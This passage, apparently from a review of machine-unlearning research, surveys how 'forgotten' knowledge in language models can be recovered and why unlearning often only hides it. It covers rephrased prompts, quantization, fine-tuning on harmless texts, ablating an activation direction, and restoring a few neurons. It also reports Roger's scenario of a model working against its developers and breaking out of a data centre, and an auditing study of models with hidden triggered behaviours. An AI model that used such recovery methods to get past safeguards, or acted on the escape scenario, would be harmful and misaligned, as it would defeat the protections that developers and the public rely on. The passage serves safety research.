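The best of the four methods lowered the recovery rate by less than 15 percentage points. Even prompts that did little more than ask the question and request a full answer succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Multiple-choice prompts worked least well, at 45% to 50% for NPO and its variants. A model can score well on forget quality and still reveal the answer because the metric compares probabilities and doesn't examine the text the model writes.

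The exact percentages are uncertain, though. A human reader checked ten replies and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a recovery. One reply gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and still scored 0.739. NPO tends to produce this kind of answer, with the right sentence pattern and the wrong facts, so the judge may have overcounted recoveries.

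Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model unlearned with SimNPO correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on him might well guess the same from his name. Gupta and colleagues compare their rates with those of the model before unlearning, but a comparison with the reference model, which was never trained on the two authors, would be more informative. If the reference model scored 30% under the same prompts, the unlearning would look rather better than it does against a baseline of zero.

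Guessing can't explain every answer. One model named the French literary prize that the same author had supposedly won, and another reproduced a long sentence about how a novelist's parents had influenced his style, so those facts were still in the weights. The study leaves the true recovery rate uncertain, but it shows that a model can score above 0.9 on forget quality and still recite what it was supposed to forget.

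Questions in other languages brought back much less. The researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. But the questions used no tricks, and a reply counted as a leak if it shared enough wording with the reference answer. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would have shared almost no wording with them.

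The model had also learned about these authors only in English, and it may never have been able to answer well in Hindi. But models are trained on text about Harry Potter in many languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily drew Harry Potter facts from Eldan and Russinovich's model. Lynch and colleagues tested the model in Spanish and Russian and found that it still showed less knowledge of Harry Potter than the original Llama 2, but the original also did poorly in those languages. Low leakage in translation is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten widely known facts.

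### Facts that return when the weights are rounded

All of these recoveries required someone to ask the right question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that forgotten text can also come back without an attack, through quantization. This routine step stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Developers rarely deploy a modern language model in its original form, as *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* points out.

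In a common version, the software divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ. With N bits per weight,

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight in the group from 0.312 to 0.318. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the values round to 0.3125 and 0.31875, so the change remains after compression.

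Unlearning typically makes small changes like this one. To protect the rest of the model, researchers keep each training step small by using a very low learning rate. The usual benchmarks use 0.00001 or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. Researchers also add a penalty when performance on the retain set gets worse. The unlearned model stays close to the original, and rounding can remove most of the difference.

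Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO with such protections on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but after compression to 4 bits the average was 83%. In one test of gradient ascent on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

This is stronger evidence of suppression than a relearning test can provide. Feng and colleagues object that in a relearning test, the tester may have taught the model the material again. But rounding the weights adds no information about Hogwarts, so any knowledge of it in the compressed model must already have been in the original weights.

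The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried higher learning rates and limited the changes to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. This reduced the recovery of forgotten material, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and larger changes also damage the rest of the model. A developer who relies on unlearning has to test the compressed version that people will use. If the weights are public, other people can compress them in ways the developer never tested.

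## Weapons-related knowledge: the WMDP test and the RMU method

Failing to delete knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is more harmful than failing to delete knowledge of Hogwarts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of language models' knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a method for removing their knowledge of the biology and the hacking.

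A whole field of expertise is harder to delete from a model than the records and facts that privacy requests concern, because the developer has only a sample of the documents the model learned it from. Li and colleagues thought deletion was still worth trying because users can get past refusals, and customers who fine-tune a model may put back dangerous knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. A company that runs a model on its own servers could delete the knowledge as the last step before letting people use the model. The model then wouldn't have the answer even if someone got past its refusals.

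### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers described how an attack would proceed, then asked what the attacker would need to know to carry it out. For a cyberattack, the stages are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control of the machine afterwards.

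The questions can only measure dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public test containing the truly dangerous information would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore ask about knowledge that leads up to that information, resembles it or forms part of it. In biology, WMDP covers topics such as expert-level virology, which lie between general facts they want a model to keep, such as what mitochondria do, and instructions for producing smallpox. Their theory is that a model without this intermediate knowledge can't help with the instructions either.

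Some evidence supports the theory. The researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But the same project wrote both sets, so this shows only that the public questions are a good proxy for somewhat more dangerous questions of the same kind.

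A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues regard a low score as better evidence of safety, but the test leaves no room for reasoning. The tester takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability immediately after the question, so a model that had lost an answer but could work it out in a few paragraphs would still get a low score.

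### How RMU scrambles a layer

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next for every word of the text. It trains one layer to produce unusable activations when the text is about a forbidden subject and normal ones otherwise.

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses a layer, the seventh in the case of Zephyr-7B. A program draws a random direction u, which is a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and multiplies it by a constant c. The result, c·u, stays the same throughout the training.
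2. The model reads text from the forget set, and the program measures how far the layer's activations are from c·u.
3. The model reads text from the retain set, and the program measures how far the activations are from those of the frozen copy.
4. The program adjusts weights in this layer and the two before it to make both distances smaller, then repeats the process with new text, for a few hundred rounds at most.

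Let h(t) be the layer's activations for word t in the model under training, and h₀(t) those in the frozen copy. The two loss terms and their sum are

L_forget = average over forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. A real layer passes on thousands of numbers per word, but this example uses two. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the target is (3.9, 5.2). A word in a virology paper with activations (1.0, −0.5) contributes 2.9² + 5.7² = 40.9 to the forget term. If a word in a harmless article originally had activations (0.4, 1.2) and now has (0.5, 1.1), the squared distance is only 0.02, but multiplied by 1,200 it adds 24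 to the sum, so the large α heavily penalizes even slight changes on harmless text.

The direction can be random because it turned out not to matter. An earlier version, CUT, pushed the activations toward what the researchers took to be a novice's view of the subject. They found that this worked because it made the activations larger, regardless of direction. Later layers have trouble processing such large activations.

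The forget set for biology consisted of research papers that the question writers had used. RMU does not train on the questions themselves, but training on these papers may well help it lower scores on the test. For cybersecurity, the researchers collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and had another language model select the relevant ones. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared collections of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because similar texts tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

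The WMDP researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge from the model because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to its general abilities.

### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after; a model would get 25% by guessing. MMLU, the general knowledge test, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the four rows below it are single subjects from that test.

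| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
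| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU did far better than the older methods tested on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the most effective of those on biology, only lowered the hazardous biology score to 43.8%. It also cut the model's score on a standard conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

The losses are concentrated in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr-7B's advantage over guessing almost disappeared in virology and fell by half in computer security. A nursing student or a junior network administrator might well ask about these subjects, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much. These losses barely affect the overall MMLU score. If all 57 subjects counted equally, reducing virology to the level of guessing would lower the average by less than half a point.

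### Ten harmless examples

Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge themselves. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, like those that had found Harry Potter facts in Eldan and Russinovich's model, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer a forbidden question succeeded within 50 steps on the original model. After RMU, the model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. They ran this search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

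Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost scores. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Their experiment could not show whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed, because it retrained the model on the material RMU was meant to remove. Feng and colleagues criticize relearning tests for this flaw.

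Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided this flaw by fine-tuning on ten harmless examples from a retain set that has no overlap with the hazardous material. They also tested a model unlearned with NPO, the best-performing method on TOFU, and a third model trained only to refuse questions on these topics. The test takes the most probable letter as the answer, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. In their tests, the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on hazardous biology and 58.1% on general knowledge.

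| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | After ten harmless examples | After altering activations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.1 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 52.1 | 29.5 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Refusal training | 49.7 | 27.9 | 57.0 | 50.7 |

After the ten examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. Ten harmless texts can't have taught it 400 answers about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The last column is even clearer evidence, because Łucki and colleagues got those results without changing any weights. They only cancelled certain patterns in the activations while the model was running, and this removed RMU's entire effect on the score.

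Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that helps explain this. According to it, much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds to its activations when it detects a harmful subject. The knowledge may be largely intact in layers that RMU never changed. Anything that removes the noise or stops the model from recognising the subject then makes the knowledge available again.

Less of the knowledge that NPO hid came back, but the model's general knowledge score fell by six points with NPO and by one with RMU. A comparison of only three methods doesn't establish a rule, but it does suggest that RMU's side effects may be small partly because it removes so little.

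### Rebuilding a capability from harmless parts

Even if a method removed the answers permanently, the model might still work them out from harmless knowledge, as in the earlier example of the route to a dangerous chemical. Barez and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a fact and a capability. A fact can come from a handful of documents, whereas a capability arises when a model combines many facts and skills, possibly from different fields.

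This makes it hard to say what belongs in the forget set. Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several attempts, redefining the target each time they discover another form the capability can take. Repeated deletion creates a further problem, because each attempt starts from a model that earlier attempts have damaged.

They also warn that deletion can weaken other safeguards. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in a new setting, such as code it is writing. A model that knew no virology would have a similar problem screening requests for biological risks. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model that no longer knows the usual way to make a dangerous chemical might find another way that is harder to detect. They present this as a risk and have no measurements of how often it happens.

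Some critics go further and say that unlearning can't remove dangerous capabilities while keeping benign ones, because almost every capability has both harmful and benign uses. For example, writing secure code requires understanding attacks, and detailed knowledge of the human body can be used to treat people or to poison them.

The objection can also be stated logically. Suppose two harmless facts, A and B, together imply a dangerous fact, C. A model that has forgotten C but kept A and B can derive C again if it reasons well enough. To prevent this, the developer could also delete A or B, which removes harmless knowledge, or damage the model's reasoning, which would make it useless for most purposes. The only other option is to teach the model not to combine A with B while it still combines other facts. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so such an odd exception would probably be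 shallow and easy to undo.

RMU's side effects only partly support this objection. If dangerous and ordinary biology were inseparable, scores on both should have fallen together, but Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and only 11% on college biology. The loss on virology was nearly total, which fits the objection better, though the method may be part of the cause. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, so the training did little to protect virology in particular.

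These scores are also weaker evidence for separability than they appear. RMU mostly blocks access to knowledge, and selectively blocking a subject is presumably easier than selectively removing it. The scores also don't test whether a model can derive C from A and B, because WMDP doesn't let it reason before answering. That gap matters more as models get better at reasoning, and the models in these experiments were small. If the critics' argument is right, unlearning should work best on isolated facts and worst on expertise that a capable model could work out from general knowledge of the subject.

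### Sparing the neighbours

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that RMU can spoil answers unrelated to weapons. When they asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green, it correctly named chlorophyll, but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when they prefaced the same question with text containing words such as "biosecurity". Better methods might reduce this damage.

This is expected if RMU fills the model's activations with noise whenever a prompt resembles the forget set. Ling and colleagues designed RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction) to move the activations toward a more useful target than a random direction. It collects 5,000 reference points from the activations that harmless text produces. For each word of the forget text, it finds the few nearest reference points and trains the model to move the word's activations toward them. The model then treats hazardous text more like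 ordinary text, which its later layers can still process.

To measure the effect, the researchers put a hazardous question before a harmless one and scored only the answer to the harmless one. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Harmless question after a hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
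| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr-7B, RA² lowered the score on harmless questions by about half as much as RMU did, with almost the same level of forgetting. When the researchers reversed the direction of the push and changed nothing else, the model forgot just as much hazardous biology, but its score on the harmless questions fell to 24.0%, no better than guessing. Where the activations end up therefore affects how well the model answers harmless questions, even if it makes little difference to the forgetting.

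The results for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, are less encouraging. RMU lowered its general knowledge score by more than 15 points, so the small losses Li and colleagues reported don't hold for every model. RA² lowered the score by about six points and still left a large gap on the harmless questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports another method that beat RMU on two small models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly better general knowledge.

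RA²'s unlearning also survived when Ling and colleagues compressed Zephyr-7B to 4 bits per weight. The model's score on hazardous biology stayed at about 29%, whereas compression had brought back most of the forgotten text in the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning might still undo the unlearning. Asking a harmless question alongside hazardous material doesn't test knowledge of virology, so these figures don't show how much legitimate virology the model kept.

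### Raising the cost of misuse

Li and colleagues describe unlearning as one part of a larger defence and suggest combining it with restricted access. The public would use the unlearned model, while virologists and security professionals could apply to use the original. This answers part of the dual-use objection, although students would still lose the model's help with introductory virology, and the company would have to verify who applicants are and why they want access. The company would also have to keep the original weights, and anyone who stole them would have all the knowledge removed from the public model.

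The findings of Łucki and colleagues also apply less directly to a model that runs only on the company's servers, because their most successful recoveries required access to the weights, which an ordinary user doesn't have. A safeguard that forces an attacker to spend more time or hire an expert may prevent some attacks, even if a determined specialist could defeat it.

It is less clear how much harder RMU makes it to recover the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues adapted the kind of automated search that had failed for Li and colleagues, and found text that brought the score back to 53.9% when placed before the questions. Their search used the model's weights, but they also cite other researchers who recovered moderate amounts of knowledge with prompts alone.

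Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a further problem, because a filter for dangerous training data would presumably not reject ten harmless texts. Li and colleagues point out that a company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into use. This may be practical, since Ling and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B in only about a minute and a half, though the largest models would need far more computation.

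RMU also has to be compared with refusal training, which developers use anyway. Łucki and colleagues tried five kinds of recovery, and in four of them they recovered less knowledge from the model trained to refuse than from the RMU model. RMU did better only when they tried to read the answers from the model's intermediate layers. It also did much less harm to general knowledge, and a company could use both methods. But on these results, RMU seems to hide knowledge no more securely than refusal training does.

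Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer repeat the unlearning, and an attacker needs only a short fine-tuning run to recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning on other facts from the deleted field can bring knowledge back, as harmless examples can. Researchers have since tried to make deletion last through later training. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, reduced relearning while leaving models able to learn new tasks, but they tested this on TOFU's invented authors and another set of facts, not on weapons-related knowledge.

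## Hidden or removed: two examinations of models that had been made to forget

A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still contain it without showing it, and the usual tests cannot distinguish the two. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods which change the weights rely on the assumption that questions and answers are enough to reveal leftover knowledge.

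Relearning tests probe more deeply, but a short one may miss some of the remaining knowledge, and a long one may teach the model the material again. Researchers also have not agreed on how few training steps make relearning suspiciously fast.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to retrain a model on hundreds of deleted facts without teaching it the answers to the questions used to test it.

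### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Now imagine a world in which the organization dates from 1949, and a model that went through the same training there. If unlearning removes the date, the weights of the two models should not differ in any predictable way afterwards, because nothing in them depends on the year any more. In the notation of information theory,

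I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Calculating this directly would mean training models on many altered histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment instead:

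1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events.
2. The developer applies unlearning to all of them.
3. The tester splits the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, with the right answers.
5. The tester asks the model about V.

Suppose the founding of the World Health Organization is in T and the opening of the Sydney Opera House is in V. Relearning the first date doesn't help the model work out the second. If the retrained model gives the right year for the opera house, that year must still have been in its weights. Retraining on T can bring it out because the developer treated both facts the same way. If unlearning taught the model a general habit of not giving such dates, retraining on T should break that habit for V as well.

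All of this depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

They also used three sets of real facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. For MMLU, they drew T and V from different subjects. From WMDP, they removed questions that tested skills or shared the same piece of information. In each case, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

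Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods of unlearning: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. For the main results, Deeb and Roger chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

### At least 88% recovery

Gradient ascent and RMU lowered the scores on the real facts, and training on wrong answers did so to a lesser extent. After retraining on T, the scores on V returned almost to where they had been. Deeb and Roger express this as

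recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

Both models first go through the same retraining on T, so any benefit from practising the question format cancels out. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on every set of real facts.

This ratio includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge the model recovered. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that knew none of the answers would score 25% by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 31%. If we count only the points above chance, the unlearned model has regained about 83% of what the original knows, so most of the knowledge was still there.

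Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge. They applied RMU to the historical dates with increasing strength. Even when accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, the model still did well on V after retraining, so sacrificing other knowledge did not remove the dates either.

The invented birthdays were an exception. Because no model knew them, Deeb and Roger first had to add them by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers it was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse than those made by the original training.

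If Deeb and Roger are right, TOFU is an easy test, since its 200 invented writers also enter the model through fine-tuning. A method that erases an invented writer might do much worse on virology that the model learned from thousands of documents. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this remains a suspicion. But Gupta and colleagues recovered facts about TOFU's writers with prompts alone, so the methods they tested seem to have failed even in the easier case.

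### What removal would be good for

Roger summed up the results in an essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), describing existing techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". He also explained why real removal would still be worth pursuing.

The more familiar reason for removing knowledge from a model is to prevent misuse, since no jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) can extract facts that are gone. Roger is at least as interested in a model that is working against its developers. It would be hard for such a model to threaten anyone with a biological weapon without knowledge of biology, or to plan around the people running the laboratory without information about their identities or precautions.

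In Roger's most unusual example, 90% of the software vulnerabilities a model has learned about are fake, and it cannot tell which. The model would still know the real ones but could make little use of them, because trying a fake one would probably expose the attempt. If breaking out of a data centre took two working vulnerabilities and the model picked them at random, it would succeed about once in a hundred tries and would probably be caught in most of the others.

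The plan risks giving users the false facts too, and people might compile lists of them. Deeb and Roger tested a simple version, training on wrong answers, and it did not work.

Roger distinguishes between knowledge that is very hard to rediscover, such as virology or the political situation around an AI company, and knowledge that a model could work out again with enough thought, such as common types of software vulnerability. Removing the second kind could still help if the model has to rediscover it in written reasoning that the developer monitors. Models that work on defence would need to keep some of this knowledge, so a developer would have to maintain several versions of its model.

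Removal cannot prevent the misuse of permitted knowledge, or stop a model from learning deleted facts from a document in its context. Roger expects models to rediscover more of what was removed as they improve, and does not think removal would contain a radically superintelligent system. Erasure is therefore useful only while models are dangerous but cannot yet reconstruct most of what they have lost.

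### Inside 23 unlearned models

Deeb and Roger's test can show that knowledge is still in a model, but not how the unlearning hid it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the answer in individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program. They studied publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

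The detailed figures appear in a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It describes 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the standard test.

Shone and Dunlap dropped the test's letters A to D and compared the probabilities the model gave to the wording of each answer. A model might choose the wrong letter for a question about password cracking and still give the highest probability to the right answer, "John the Ripper", a password-cracking tool. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

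Some of those answers may have been easy to guess from their wording. But a model guessing at random would rank the right one first only a quarter of the time, so changing the scoring was enough to show that a good deal of knowledge had survived.

凤凰网 describes two ways in which the models hid it.

- **A disturbance set off by the topic.** Text about cybersecurity works like a code word. When the model reads it, something scrambles the model's internal calculations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.
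- **A block near the output.** The right answer seems to take shape in the middle layers, and the last layers then push it down. This happened with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning. Some neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active as before, and with TAR up to several hundred times.

The disturbance resembles the noise RMU produces. A method that scrambles everything after the word "malware" will score very well on a test about malware.

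### A few dozen neurons and one direction

Shone and Dunlap then tried to undo the hiding. Each model they tested had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

This striking result is imperfect evidence that the rest of the model still held the answers, because the restored neurons came from the original model and could have brought back some of the missing knowledge. They are unlikely to have brought back much, since a few dozen neurons are only about one in ten thousand of the model's total.

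A different experiment avoids most of this difficulty. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. If h is the list of activations and d is a list of the same size that represents this direction, with a total length of 1, a program can cancel the shift with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

The product h · d measures how far the activations extend along d. Subtracting that multiple of d from h removes everything in this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h = (1, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 4.6 and h′ is (−1.76, 1.32).

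In models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing this single direction raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The direction was the same for every question, so it could hardly have supplied hundreds of different answers. They must have come from what was left in the models.

This result also suggests that 14 out of 23 is an undercount. Before the correction, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would not have counted among the 14, even though they still held most of the knowledge.

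### What it takes to delete one fact

The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives some idea of what real deletion would involve. Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers gave up too soon on individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output.

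One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more probable, so the combination is less random than it looks. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

Facts are still spread over many neurons. According to 凤凰网, making the model lose a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 test facts. These neurons mostly concerned related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable. This makes deletion look more feasible than superposition alone would suggest, because a developer could at least find out what each neuron contributes before changing it.

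Erasing one piece of knowledge can damage another. Switching off the "John" neuron to erase a hacking tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible. A model that has lost a fact may also give a wrong answer instead of none. After the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges. The mistake is plausible enough that a user who did not know the answer would probably believe it.

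Shone and Dunlap knew which questions to ask the unlearned models, but developers looking for hidden knowledge or behaviour often don't know what to ask. To test whether neurons could help in that situation too, Shone and Dunlap gave an AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours and 10 without. Some were hiding a secret word, and one talked about Israeli cuisine only if the year was 2027, a date that none of the audit's prompts mentioned.

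The auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it had access only to the models' answers. This rose to 61% when it could also amplify the main changes that fine-tuning had made, and to 75% with neuron readings. The grader was also Claude Opus 5.5, although it could check the auditor's findings against descriptions of the training.

### Networks small enough to read

In a large language model, all evidence of whether knowledge was hidden or removed is indirect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge from the weights.

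The networks had two layers and learned logical formulas. A formula consists of several clauses, each a group of variables such as x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. The network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some neurons have high weights for the variables of a particular clause, so a researcher can see the clause in the table of weights. Other neurons prevent false positives.

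Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make the networks forget a clause: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. For task vectors, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They chose settings that left the network unable to recognise the clause at all but still able to recognise the others.

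They then measured how far the pattern of weights for the forgotten clause had changed, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 an unrelated one. They fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 passes through the data and counted the passes a network needed before it again recognised the clause in 80% of cases. The table shows the median number of passes for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

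| Method | Change in the pattern | Training on the forgotten clause | Training on all clauses | Training on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (in 46% of runs) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (in 83% of runs) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

After gradient ascent, the network failed every question about the clause, yet the pattern that encoded it was almost unchanged. The measure does not account for the size of the weights, so the pattern may have weakened, but anyone reading the table of weights could still have found the clause. Distillation produced a network with a new pattern, and the clause did not return unless later training concentrated on it.

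The last column is the most surprising, because the clause often came back even though the training data did not contain it. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. Unlearning may have changed the weights so little that almost any further training could accidentally undo the change, or the clauses may be connected so that training on the others reverses the unlearning.

To decide between these explanations, they compared the direction in which unlearning had moved the weights with the direction in which later training moved them. In the networks unlearned with task vectors, when the training data were unrelated to the forgotten clause, an average of at least 96% of the later movement lay along the same line. Movement in a random direction would give about 42% for a clause of four variables. The percentage would be the same whether the weights moved back or further away, but most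 of these networks regained the clause, so they had evidently moved back. Accidental drift is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Something similar may have happened when Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's knowledge of biology with ten harmless texts. But Kodama and colleagues studied a two-layer network that checks logical formulas, which is very different from a language model, and they leave larger models to future work.

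### When a recovery fails

If a tester recovers the knowledge without supplying it, the knowledge was still in the weights. A failed recovery shows only that one attempt did not work. Deeb and Roger point out, for example, that their own test could miss hidden facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the model, because bringing back the facts in T might then do nothing for those in V.

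Deeb and Roger built a model to see how serious this problem is. They taught invented birthdays to the first half of its layers until it got 98% right, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the model. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays and could not simply stop giving any. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised the score on the hidden ones to 83%. The test worked in this case, but they are unsure how well the case represents hiding that arises by itself.

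One comment under Roger's essay raises the opposite worry. Suppose someone cleanly cut all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly that shape, and a little training on the books might then restore everything. The test would count the knowledge as hidden when it had really been removed. A reply questions whether such a hole would be safe. For example, if someone had replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could recover the originals by reversing the answers.

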